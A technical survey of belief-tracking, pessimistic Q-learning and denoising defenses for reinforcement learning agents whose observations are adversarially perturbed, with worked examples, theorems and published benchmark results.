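# Belief-state and denoising defenses against perturbed observations in reinforcement learning

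## Perturbed observations and what an agent can infer from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by taking actions, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting its behavior to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to choose the actions, and it has produced agents that play video games from raw pixels and control simulated robots. These agents share a weakness with other neural networks. An attacker who can alter what an agent observes, even by amounts too small for a person to notice, can often make it act disastrously. The attacker does not have to change the environment. In the video game Pong, for example, an attacker can change where the ball appears to the agent without moving the ball.

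In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) attacked a standard agent that wins at Pong by the maximum margin of 21 points. When the attacker could shift each pixel in the agent's observations by at most one grey level out of 255, the agent lost by 21 points.

Most defenses try to train the agent so that its actions don't depend on small changes in the input. Another family relies more on computation done while the agent is acting. These defenses treat each observation as uncertain evidence about the true state of the environment and infer what that state could be.

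### The decision process and the attack

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities π(a | s) over actions. The return is the total reward of an episode, though theorems usually use the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

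The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted return from following it starting in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in every state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q-values.

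The attack takes place after training, with the policy frozen. At each step, the attacker reads the true state s and gives the agent a perturbed observation s̃ within distance ε of s, where ε is the attack budget. The agent never receives s, so it draws its action from π(· | s̃). The reward and next state still depend on the true state s and the action. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel or coordinate, so a budget of 1/255 on an image allows every pixel to change by up to that amount at once.

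*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this setting its usual formal name, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process plus, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. The paper's motivating example is a car with an inaccurate GPS reading. The error doesn't change the car's actual position, but a planner that trusts the reading may drive the car into a wall. An older literature on "robust" Markov decision processes studies changes to the transition rule, such as those caused by a different mass or friction. In that setting, the agent observes the state correctly but the environment behaves unexpectedly.

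Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Sun and Zheng assume that it knows both the policy and the environment's dynamics, and that it can perturb the agent's observations at every step. Other work assumes that the attacker knows the policy but has to learn about the dynamics by watching.

### How attackers choose the perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the observation s̃ that minimizes Q(s, π(s̃)), the Q-value in the true state s of the action the agent picks on seeing s̃. It starts at s and repeatedly takes a small gradient step that lowers this value, moving the result back inside the budget if the step leaves it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version evaluated Q at the perturbed observation instead of the true state, and that the corrected version attacks more successfully. They also warn that PGD fails even against a fragile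 policy if the Q-function is poorly learned or its gradients are uninformative, so a failed PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness.

MinBest, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, finds the best action in s and then searches for the s̃ that makes the agent least likely to choose it. Its simpler objective does not depend on which worse action the agent takes instead.

Both attacks treat each step separately, so they can miss the worst outcome. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a gridworld in which the routes to the goal and to the trap pass through the same cell, and both require a move to the right there. An attack that always pushes the agent off its best action blocks the move that would have led to the trap. Letting the attacker skip some steps does not fully solve this, because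 in another of their grids the wrong action that the attack induces is harmless. Q-values include future rewards, but Q-values learned without an attacker are estimated as if no further perturbations will occur, so they don't reflect harm that takes several coordinated perturbations.

Planning such a sequence is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Once the agent's policy is frozen, the agent is just one more part of the attacker's surroundings. The attacker's states are the true states, its "actions" are the observations it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. In symbols, following Sun and Zheng:

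P̃(s′ | s, s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a)

R̃(s, s̃) = −Σₐ π(a | s̃) R(s, a)

The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, since the next true state depends only on the current one and on what the attacker shows. In their 2020 proof, Zhang and colleagues enforce the budget by attaching a large penalty to any observation outside B(s). Standard theory then implies that an optimal deterministic attack exists, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. The argument requires the agent's policy to use only the current observation. If the agent also has a memory, its actions depend on that memory, so the attacker's state has to include it.

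Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the idea to simulated walking robots. Without access to the policy's gradients, the learned attacker made the robots move away from the goal and earn a large negative reward, whereas an earlier strong attack had made them stop moving and earn a small positive one.

When an agent plays from pixels, the attacker's action is a whole image, and learning to choose among images is nearly infeasible. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021; not the Sun and Zheng cited elsewhere in this report) proposes PA-AD, an attack that divides the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns which way to push the agent's action probabilities. On an Atari game, this direction has at most 18 components, one per action. The actor, which does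 no learning, then computes the perturbation that pushes the policy as far in that direction as the budget permits. Sun and colleagues prove that some attack that always pushes as far as it can is optimal, so considering only such attacks does not rule out the strongest one. PA-AD requires access to the policy network itself.

A defense can look more robust than it is when it is tested against only one attack. Sun and Zheng tested a hardened agent on Freeway, a game about crossing a road, with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Its average score was 30 both without an attack and under PGD, but 18.3 under MinBest and 9.5 under PA-AD.

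### Training against perturbations

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) calls adversarial training the most used defense against such attacks. In the wider sense of any training-based defense, it has two main approaches. The first adds a smoothness penalty. SA-DQN, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, penalizes the Q-network whenever some observation within the budget would give another action a higher Q-value than the action that is best in the true state. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains on a loss computed from the worst outputs the network could give within the budget. WocaR trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return under attack, and weights its penalty by how much each state matters. CAR-DQN aims to keep the largest error in the Q-values small, whereas ordinary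 training aims for a small average error. The second approach is alternating training. ATLA, from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, trains the attacker for a while, then trains the agent against that attacker, and repeats the cycle.

The penalties were a response to the failure of a simpler method used in early work, which trained the agent on attacked frames, as one would train an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Pong, attacking half the frames at a budget of 1/255. The agent's return without an attack fell from 21 to about 10, and its return under attack was still −21. SA-DQN scored 21 with and without the attack.

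A theorem in the same paper gives a reasonable motivation for the smoothness penalty, though it guarantees little about the resulting agents. Let D be the largest total variation distance (the usual measure of difference between two probability distributions) between the agent's action probabilities in a true state and in any observation the attacker could show in its place. An optimal attacker can then reduce the policy's value by at most αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward in absolute size. The loss is therefore small if the action probabilities barely change. But with γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no attack can reduce the value by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if D is below roughly 0.01. For a DQN, which always takes its top action, D is either 0 or 1, and the bound helps only if no allowed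 perturbation changes the action in any state.

Smoothing the network does not address weaknesses in the policy itself. Zhang and colleagues (2021) place an agent in a small gridworld with a goal and some traps, and store its policy in a table so that no neural network can cause its failures. The attacker may report the agent's position as one of the four neighboring cells. The agent walks straight to the goal when there is no attacker, but the attacker makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. The policy, though optimal when observations are accurate, is bad when they might be off by one cell. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish fragile function approximation from the intrinsic weakness of a policy, and they aim ATLA at the latter.

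### Whether a best policy exists

An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, and this policy can be both deterministic and stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. But Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a state-adversarial process, in which the agent's observations are under attack, may have no stationary policy that is best from every state, even if the policy can randomize.

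Their counterexample has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted return is 100. The attacker may show any state in place of any other, so the observation carries no information. The values under the optimal attack are as follows.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
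|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that gets 100 from every state without an attacker gets nothing under attack, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. The attack doesn't affect a policy that tosses a coin to choose its action, since that policy ignores what it sees. But no policy does best from every starting state under attack. To get 100 from S₂, the agent must stay whatever state it is shown, and an agent that always stays gets nothing from S₁, because it never leaves and staying there gives no reward.

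The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best from every initial state. He and colleagues (2023) showed that if the distribution of initial states is known, there is a policy that maximizes the expected value under the optimal attack. Sun and Zheng use this result to define an approximately optimal defense. A defender who knows the distribution can weigh gains from one initial state against losses from another. If the three states above are equally likely starts, always staying averages about 67 and the coin averages 50, so the defender can at least rank the two policies.

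In the same example, an agent with a little memory can earn 100 against any attacker if it knows that it starts in S₁. It ignores its observations, moves once, and stays from then on. A stationary policy cannot do this, because the agent has to remember that it has already moved. Here the starting state, the agent's own actions and the dynamics fully determine the true state, even though every observation is useless.

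### Treating the observation as evidence

Real cases fall between this extreme and an accurate sensor. The attacker has a budget, so if the perturbed observation s̃ must be within ε of the true state s, the agent can rule out every state farther than ε from s̃. The environment's dynamics rule out more states. For example, a ball that was near the left edge of the screen one frame ago cannot now be at the right edge, whatever the picture shows. These exclusions accumulate over the history of observations and actions, since a state is possible now only if the agent could have reached it from a state that was possible before. The result is a belief, the agent's estimate of which true states are possible or likely.

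Sun and Zheng argue for this approach with two criticisms of training-based defenses. Most of these defenses make no systematic use of history or dynamics. Methods such as SA-DQN also choose actions from true states during training but from perturbed observations afterwards, a difference the smoothness penalty is meant to compensate for. An agent that reasons about the true state can do so in the same way in both phases.

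Acting on uncertain evidence is not a new problem. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never receives the state itself, only an observation x that occurs with probability O(x | s). An agent that knows O and P can keep a probability b(s) for each state and update it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing x:

b′(s′) ∝ O(x | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

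The sum propagates the old belief through the dynamics, and the factor O(x | s′) weights each candidate state by the probability of the new observation in that state. Applying the formula unchanged to an attacked sensor treats the attack as ordinary sensor noise.

A partially observable process has a fixed observation rule, O, which the agent can learn and which does not change when the agent changes its policy. Under attack, however, an opponent picks the rule, possibly after studying the policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that fixed observation probabilities cannot express the worst case. Sun and Zheng add that the attacker's rule shifts during training, as the simulated attacker responds to a changing agent, and is unknown when the agent is in use. They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the agent) commits to a policy and a follower (the attacker)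 responds to it.

The two models coincide if the attacker stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that an agent training against one unchanging attacker faces a partially observable process, and that its best policy generally depends on history. In their gridworld, a standard solver for such processes found a robust, history-dependent policy against the same attacker that had driven the memoryless agent into the traps. They therefore gave ATLA a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and found that it could be more robust than a network that reads only the current observation. However, a policy fitted to one attacker is not guaranteed to be robust against another.

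A defender who wants to reason about the true state must decide what to use in place of O. The cautious option is to drop the probabilities and keep only what the budget guarantees. This gives a belief set, a list or region of possible true states, from which the agent can take the pessimistic action, the one whose worst value over the set is highest. A correctly computed set always contains the true state if the attacker stays within the budget, but the set may be so large that the pessimistic action is too cautious. The alternative is to learn what observations look like under sample attacks, or what true states look like in general, and estimate the likely state from that. This estimate can be much more precise, but it can also give high confidence to the wrong state when the attack differs from the samples.

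### Four tasks and their shared assumptions

Defenses in this family perform one or more of four tasks. Tracking maintains a belief about the true state from step to step and chooses actions that are acceptable across the states the belief includes. Cleaning, or purification, passes the observation through a generative model, often a diffusion model like those that produce images from noise, to remove the perturbation before the policy acts. Reconstruction predicts the current state from past observations and actions, relying less on the latest observation, which the attacker may have changed. Detection only decides whether an observation, or a sequence of them, shows signs of tampering, and does not determine what the agent should do after an alarm. These tasks handle different kinds of perturbation. Cleaning relies on the perturbed image looking unlike anything the environment produces.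 A semantic perturbation turns one plausible scene into another, so it leaves little to remove, though the new scene may still contradict the history.

Nearly all of these defenses need clean training data and a training environment free of attacks. Sun and Zheng assume, as they say most earlier work does, that the agent can train without interference and knows the attack budget or an estimate of it, though their image-cleaning method does not need the budget. A clean environment is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder for a robot or vehicle whose only records come from sensors that an attacker might already have compromised. Sun and Zheng list the need for a clean environment as a limitation and suggest learning from recorded, possibly poisoned trajectories as future work. Clean data matter more for these defenses than for a smoothness penalty because the defense learns what a normal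 observation looks like from the training data. If those data already contain the attacker's changes, a detector will learn to accept them and a cleaner will learn to leave them in.

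## Tracking the set of possible true states

Sun and Zheng use a belief set in their defense for agents with low-dimensional observations, such as a pair of coordinates. The agent begins with every state within the budget ε of its first observation. After each action, it replaces the set with all the states it could have reached from any state in it. When the next observation arrives, it crosses off every state more than ε away from that observation. If B_ε(x) is the set of states within ε of x, the belief set Mₜ at step t follows these rules:

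M₀ = B_ε(s̃₀)

M′ₜ = {s′ : P(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ}

Mₜ₊₁ = M′ₜ ∩ B_ε(s̃ₜ₊₁)

The set is guaranteed to contain the true state only if the attacker stays within its budget and the agent knows which transitions are possible. Under these conditions, the true state is within ε of the first observation, so it starts in the set. If it is in the set at one step, the next true state is reachable from the set and lies within ε of the next observation, so it remains in the set after the update. This holds however the attacker chooses its perturbations within the budget.

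Researchers who study partially observable processes call this set the belief support. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses it to build shields, which block actions that might be unsafe. In that paper, a state stays in the set if it has some chance of producing the observation, whereas under attack, a state stays in the set if the attacker could have shown the agent that observation in that state.

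Because the rule for M′ₜ ignores probabilities, a one-in-a-million transition counts as much as a near-certain one. If the dynamics include Gaussian noise, every state can be reached from every other, even if the probability is tiny. M′ₜ is then the whole state space, and the history rules out nothing. The designer has to exclude the unlikely transitions, and the guarantee no longer holds if one of them happens.

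### A worked example

Suppose an agent moves along the integers, one step to the right each turn, and ε = 2. It observes 5, then 8, then 5.

| Observation | Reachable from the previous set | Within 2 of the observation | Belief set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (none yet) | 3 to 7 | {3, 4, 5, 6, 7} |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 6 to 10 | {6, 7, 8} |
| 5 | 7 to 9 | 3 to 7 | {7} |

Three observations, two of them false, are enough to determine the agent's exact position. The agent must have started at 5, and the attacker must have left the first observation unchanged, added 2 to the second, and subtracted 2 from the third. The attacker revealed the true state by switching from one extreme of its perturbation budget to the other.

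An attacker can avoid detection by adding 2 to every observation. If the true positions are 5, 6, 7 and the agent sees 7, 8, 9, the belief set is {5, …, 9}, then {6, …, 10}, then {7, …, 11}. The set always contains five candidates, and the true state is always the lowest. An unattacked sensor also leaves five candidates, with the true state in the middle. The agent cannot distinguish these two cases using the observations alone.

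In this example, the offset is the shown position minus the true position. The set has 2ε + 1 members, minus the difference between the largest and smallest offsets so far. History therefore protects the agent more when the attacker varies its perturbations more. PGD and MinBest choose each perturbation separately, without considering what the sequence reveals.

Uncertain movement makes the inference less precise. If the agent might move 0, 1 or 2 places each turn, the observations 5, 8, 5 leave {6, 7} instead of {7}, because each action enlarges the set before the next observation narrows it.

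### Choosing one action for the whole set

Given the set, the agent takes the pessimistic action:

aₜ = argmaxₐ min over m in Mₜ of Q(m, a)

Suppose the set is {6, 7, 8} and the agent can go left or right, with these Q-values:

| Action | State 6 | State 7 | State 8 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Right | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 |

The agent goes left, because the worst value for left is 2 and the worst for right is 1. Left is worth 7 less than right if the true state is 6, 1 less if it is 7, and 5 more if it is 8. Sun and Zheng mention choosing by the average or the best case as alternatives that trade robustness against efficiency differently, and here the average would favor right. But an average over the set treats the three states as equally likely, and the attacker can influence which states are in the set. Shrinking the set is a safer way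 to reduce the loss. If another observation rules out 6 and 8, the agent goes right, which is the better action in state 7.

A pessimistic agent loses no value when one action is best in every state of the set, because that action's worst value is at least as high as any other action's. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that in real environments, few states have a neighbor within the perturbation budget whose best action is different. If so, pessimism usually loses nothing. How rare such states are must depend on the budget, though, since a larger ball around a state is more likely to include states across a wall or on the other side of an obstacle.

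Picking the action with the best worst case can greatly lower an agent's score when there is no attack. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, tested CARRL, an older method that picks actions this way but keeps no history. Without an attack, CARRL scored 13.0 on Pong, where an undefended agent and the other defenses scored 21, and 18.5 on Freeway, where the undefended agent scored 29.

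A milder option is to choose the action in some other way and use the worst case only to check it. *GUARDIAN* (2026) does this for controllers that use a neural network to estimate their state from a sensor reading. It bounds every estimate the network could give for readings within ε of the one received, then widens the bounds by the network's known error. If the planned action is safe from every state in the resulting set, even under the worst disturbance, the controller carries it out. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action. Pessimism can therefore reduce performance only when the planned action might be dangerous, but the designer needs a separate measure of safety for each state.

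### Learning values under the same rule

Q-values learned without an attacker don't account for later perturbations, so they overstate the return an agent will get under attack. If the agent's true state is 6 and its belief set is {6, 7, 8}, it goes left and gets 2, but ordinary Q-learning values the action that led there as if the agent would go right and get 9. Earlier decisions would then be based on returns the agent won't get. Sun and Zheng avoid this by using the pessimistic rule in both training and testing.

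Their basic algorithm, pessimistic Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for every true state and action. During training the agent's program has access to true states and simulates the attacker. Each step has four parts:

1. For every possible observation s̃, set π(s̃) to the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over B_ε(s̃).
2. For every true state s, let the simulated attacker choose ω(s), the observation within the budget for which the action π(ω(s)) has the lowest Q-value in s.
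3. Show the agent ω(s) and take the action π(ω(s)), with an occasional random action for exploration. Record the reward R and the next true state s′.
4. Move Q(s, a) toward R + γQ(s′, π(ω(s′))).

The last term is the value of the action that the agent will take under attack in the true next state. In the example, this is the 2 from going left in state 6. This basic version uses the full ball B_ε(s̃) as its belief. An agent that tracks the set of possible true states uses Mₜ instead.

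### How much pessimism can cost

Sun and Zheng prove a bound for a close relative of this algorithm. Pessimistic Q-iteration knows P and R and updates all Q-values at once in each round, instead of learning from experience. It too uses the full ball. The proof assumes that rewards never exceed R_max and that rewards and transition probabilities change gradually from state to state, with constants l_r and l_p:

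|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| ≤ l_r‖s₁ − s₂‖

|P(s′ | s₁, a) − P(s′ | s₂, a)| ≤ l_p‖s₁ − s₂‖

Let Q* be the best possible Q-values without an attacker, and let Qⁿ be the Q-values of the policy from round n when the simulated attacker responds to it. Theorem 1 states that

lim supₙ ‖Q* − Qⁿ‖ ≤ [(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)²] Δ, where Δ = 2εγ(l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)).

The norm is the largest gap over all states and actions, and |S| is the number of states. The factor 2ε arises because the observation is at most ε from the true state, and the worst state the agent considers is at most ε from the observation. The agent therefore plans for a state at most 2ε from the true one. Since Q-values change gradually, planning for the wrong state introduces an error of at most Δ per round. These errors add up to Δ/(1 − γ) in the Q-values and to the full bound in the value of the policy.

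With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, so the theorem is informative only when Δ is below about 0.005 R_max. In the worked example, a line of ten positions with deterministic moves, l_p is 1, and with ε = 2 the second term alone makes Δ equal to 3,960 R_max. The bound on the loss is then about 79 million R_max.

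The theorem shows that the loss falls to zero in proportion to ε. It compares the agent with one that faces no attack, which is a harder standard than the best possible defense under attack. But the theorem does not cover the tracked belief set, neural networks, or continuous spaces. In continuous spaces, |S| is infinite and, if transitions are deterministic, a tiny change in the current state moves all the probability to a different next state.

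The Q-values may also never converge. Convergence proofs for ordinary Q-learning rely on each update bringing any two sets of Q-values closer together. Sun and Zheng construct an example with three states and three actions in which every action leads to the second state and the attacker can show the agent any observation. They take two tables of Q-values that differ by at most 10. The pessimistic action is a₁ under the first table and a₂ under the second, and in the second state these have values 11 and 0. After one update the tables therefore differ by 11γ, which is more than 10 if γ exceeds 10/11. The usual convergence proof therefore fails, though the example doesn't show the algorithm itself failing to converge. In practice, a policy that keeps switching between actions late in training while its Q-values rise and fall would be a sign of this problem.

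### Approximating the set with a particle filter

In a continuous space, the agent can't list every candidate state, and intersecting regions in many dimensions is hard. For their deep version, BP-DQN, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with predictions from a particle-filter recurrent neural network (PF-RNN), which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2020. Instead of summarizing the history in one internal vector, as an ordinary recurrent network does, a PF-RNN keeps several weighted vectors, called particles. After each action and observation, it updates every particle and uses an approximation to Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that fit the evidence. An output layer turns a particle into a predicted state.

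BP-DQN converts each of 30 particles into a predicted state, treats these predictions as the belief set, and takes the pessimistic action over them. It does not use the particle weights to choose the action, so one implausible particle can determine it. Sun and Zheng train the PF-RNN before the policy, on 30 trajectories in which the agent acts at random and a random attacker perturbs its observations. Their method for images, DP-DQN, uses the output of a diffusion model as the belief set.

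With this approximation, the belief is no longer guaranteed to contain the true state, because all thirty predictions can miss it. The training data also make some misses more likely than others. If the data come from a random attacker whose offsets change direction from step to step, the network can learn to average them out, but averaging does not remove a constant offset.

The published training and test procedures for BP-DQN differ in a way that matters to anyone reimplementing it. In training, the agent intersects the predicted states with the ε-ball around the current observation before it acts. The test procedure has no such step. If it is followed as written, the agent acts on a prediction made from earlier observations and actions, and the latest observation affects its behavior only from the next step on. This would protect the agent against a sudden large perturbation, but it would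 also delay its response to anything unexpected.

The other detail concerns the learning target, the value toward which training moves the Q-network. The printed target is

R + γ maxₐ min over m in Mₜ of Q(m, a),

with the belief from the current step t, although the value of the next state should depend on the next belief, Mₜ₊₁. Suppose the belief is perfect, so that Mₜ contains only the true state sₜ. The printed target then makes no reference to the next state at all, and no value could spread backward from a goal to the states that lead to it. This suggests a misprint, and the released code is the place to settle which belief the experiments used. With the index corrected, the target is still more cautious than the one in the basic algorithm. It credits the agent with the worst value in the set, while pessimistic Q-learning credits it with the value in the true next state. If the true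 state is 8 in the earlier example, the deep version records 2 for going left and the basic version records 6.

### Results in a continuous gridworld

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN in a 10 × 10 map with walls, a pot of gold and a bomb. The state is the agent's coordinates. Each action moves the agent 0.5 units in one of eight directions, or leaves it in place if a wall is in the way. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 200 for reaching the gold and loses 50 for reaching the bomb. If it reaches neither, the episode ends after 100 steps with a return of −100. A perturbation turns one valid position into another, so the agent cannot detect it from the current observation alone. The larger perturbation budget, 0.5, equals the length of one move. The table gives average returns over ten episodes.

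| Method | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.5 | MinBest, ε = 0.1 | MinBest, ε = 0.5 | PA-AD, ε = 0.1 | PA-AD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | 128 | −53 | 98.2 | 98.2 | −10.7 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | 46 | −100 | −5.8 | −100 | −97.5 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 | −100 | −63.2 | −100 | −63.2 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −100 | −96.1 | −96.1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
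| BP-DQN | 163 | 165 | 176 | 147 | 114 | 171.9 | 177.2 |

BP-DQN has the best average in every column. Under PGD at ε = 0.5, it scores 176, compared with −100 for SA-DQN. However, a large part of this 276-point gap reflects agents that never learned the task. Even without an attack, the best of the three training-based defenses scored 20.8, while plain DQN scored 156.5. Sun and Zheng ran SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN with the default settings from the original papers. They suspect that these methods suffer from the mismatch between training and testing and from loose estimates of how far the network's outputs can change.

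Plain DQN is a fairer comparison. BP-DQN beats it by 229 points under PGD at the larger budget and by 213 under PA-AD, but by only 16 under MinBest. BP-DQN also trained for longer, since it started from a trained DQN and continued for another million frames. Ten episodes also leave a lot of uncertainty. BP-DQN's score of 114 under MinBest has a standard deviation of 114, which is roughly what two failures in ten episodes would produce. PA-AD is supposed to find near-optimal attacks, but BP-DQN scored 63 points more against it than against MinBest at the same budget, so PA-AD was far from the worst case for BP-DQN.

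An ablation under PGD at ε = 0.5 tested tracking and pessimism separately. Plain DQN scored −53. Running it on a single predicted state, which adds tracking without pessimism, raised the score by about 99 points, to 45.7. The trained BP-DQN network scored −71 when random points from the ε-ball replaced the tracked belief, so pessimism without tracking gave no improvement over plain DQN. With both, the agent scored 176. The ablation does not isolate the two effects perfectly, because the −71 agent learned its Q-values with small, informative beliefs. An agent trained on full balls from the start might do better. The ablation also lacks a variant that trains like BP-DQN but averages over the particles, which would show how much the worst-case rule itself contributes.

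In a further experiment in the appendix, BP-DQN's return without an attack falls from 163 to 102 when the agent trains in a compromised environment. Sun and Zheng still gave this agent 30 clean episodes for training the belief model. They then trained the policy while a PGD attacker with a budget of 0.1 perturbed its observations, and stored the average of the predicted states wherever the normal method stores the true state. Under PA-AD at ε = 0.5, the return fell from 177.2 to 13.1. The loss in this environment is substantial, though Sun and Zheng describe it as small, and the standard deviations of 109 to 140 indicate that many episodes failed. At ε = 0.5 the agent also faced a stronger attack than it had trained against, but the drop at ε = 0 suggests that the method needs true states during training for more than fitting the belief model.

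### Wrong budgets, wrong dynamics and empty sets

The exact update fails when one of its assumptions is false, and the number line shows how. Each row below lists the belief set after each observation. In the first three rows the attacker's actual budget is 2.

| Situation | Belief sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent assumes ε = 1; true 5, 6, 7; shown 5, 8, 5 | {4, 5, 6}, {7}, empty | Excludes the true state at the second observation, empty at the third |
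| Agent assumes ε = 1; true 5, 6, 7; shown 7, 8, 9 | {6, 7, 8}, {7, 8, 9}, {8, 9, 10} | Never contains the true state and never becomes empty |
| Agent assumes ε = 3; true 5, 6, 7; shown 5, 8, 5 | {2, …, 8}, {5, …, 9}, {6, 7, 8} | Contains the true state, with three candidates instead of one |
| No attack, ε = 2, but a wall holds the agent at 5 | {3, …, 7}, {4, …, 7}, {5, 6, 7}, {6, 7}, {7}, empty | Excludes the true state at the fourth observation, empty at the sixth |

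Underestimating the budget is more dangerous than overestimating it, which only makes the agent too cautious. With an underestimate, the set can shrink to a single wrong state, as in the first row, and the agent then acts with no caution. An empty set proves that some assumption is false, but the set may become empty only after the agent has acted on the error, and against a constant offset it never does. An empty set also doesn't identify which assumption is false. In the last row, every observation is accurate, and the set becomes empty because the agent's model leaves out the wall.

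It makes sense to run the tracker without an attacker first, because any empty set in that test points to an error in the dynamics model. In a simulator, the designer can also count how often the belief contains the true state. A particle filter almost never contains the true state exactly, so the designer can instead measure the distance from the true state to the nearest particle. If the belief shrinks while this distance grows, the tracker is becoming more certain and less accurate.

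A designer without an exact model can estimate the reachable states from recorded trajectories. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) does this while allowing for errors in the records. It surrounds each recorded trajectory with a region of radius R, which reflects how much the designer trusts the data, and bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves the estimated set. A larger R makes the tracker less likely to exclude the true state but leaves more candidates at every step.

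Sun and Zheng don't specify what to do when the set is empty. The obvious choice is to restart from the ε-ball around the latest observation, but this discards the history just when the attacker may have exceeded its budget, and the new ball may not contain the true state either. The alternative is to treat the empty set as an alarm and switch to a safe behavior. With 30 particles, the intersection can be empty even when the budget and the dynamics are right, because no prediction happens to fall inside the ball.

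### Attackers who steer the belief

An attacker who stays within the budget can't remove the true state from the exact set, but it can still choose which false states the set includes. On the number line, an offset of +2 from the start puts four false states to the right of the true state, and an offset of −2 puts four to its left. If the false states on one side make a bad action look safest, the attacker can keep the agent choosing that action for as long as the Q-values favor it. Sun and Zheng call it an open problem to develop a strong attacker that exploits or manipulates the belief, so their results don't measure this danger. The attacker may have more freedom against a learned belief, because it can look for sequences that lead the particles away from the true state. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that false observations that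 fit the history perfectly are hard to detect without access to the true state.

One response is to reason about what the attacker would want to show. Belaire and colleagues assign each state in the ε-ball a probability according to how useful the observation would be to an attacker in that state. In their method A3B, a candidate state s receives the score

z(s) = D(π(s̃), π(s)) / D(π(ν(s)), π(s)),

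where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and ν(s) is the observation that a PGD attacker would show in state s. The belief in s is proportional to e^z(s). If a much more disruptive observation was available in s, the score is low, since an attacker in s would probably have shown that one instead.

Belaire and colleagues consider the worst-case rule too conservative, and train the agent to balance ordinary reward against the expected error under these beliefs. In a simulated highway-merging task, A3B scored 14.91 without an attack and 14.89 under PGD. The best defense they compared it with scored 12.02 under PGD. However, A3B has no dynamics model, and its main version uses only the current observation. It also uses the belief only during training; afterward, the policy acts directly on the observation it receives. An attacker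 who chose a less disruptive observation would mislead the belief, and the score has no term for this.

A more principled approach is to compute the best strategies for the agent and the attacker when each remembers the past. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remains true even when policies can use the whole history. For a known distribution of starting states, the paper turns the problem into a game in which only the attacker sees the true state, and solves it by tightening upper and lower bounds on the agent's value until they nearly meet.

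They solved a short version of Freeway with 12 decisions and two possible starting states that the attacker could make look alike. They had to add the uncertain start because the agent could play optimally from the standard one without looking at the screen. The game's value to the agent was 0.857 with no attacker, about 0.759 with an attacker when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both sides memory therefore recovered about 59% of the value lost to the attack.

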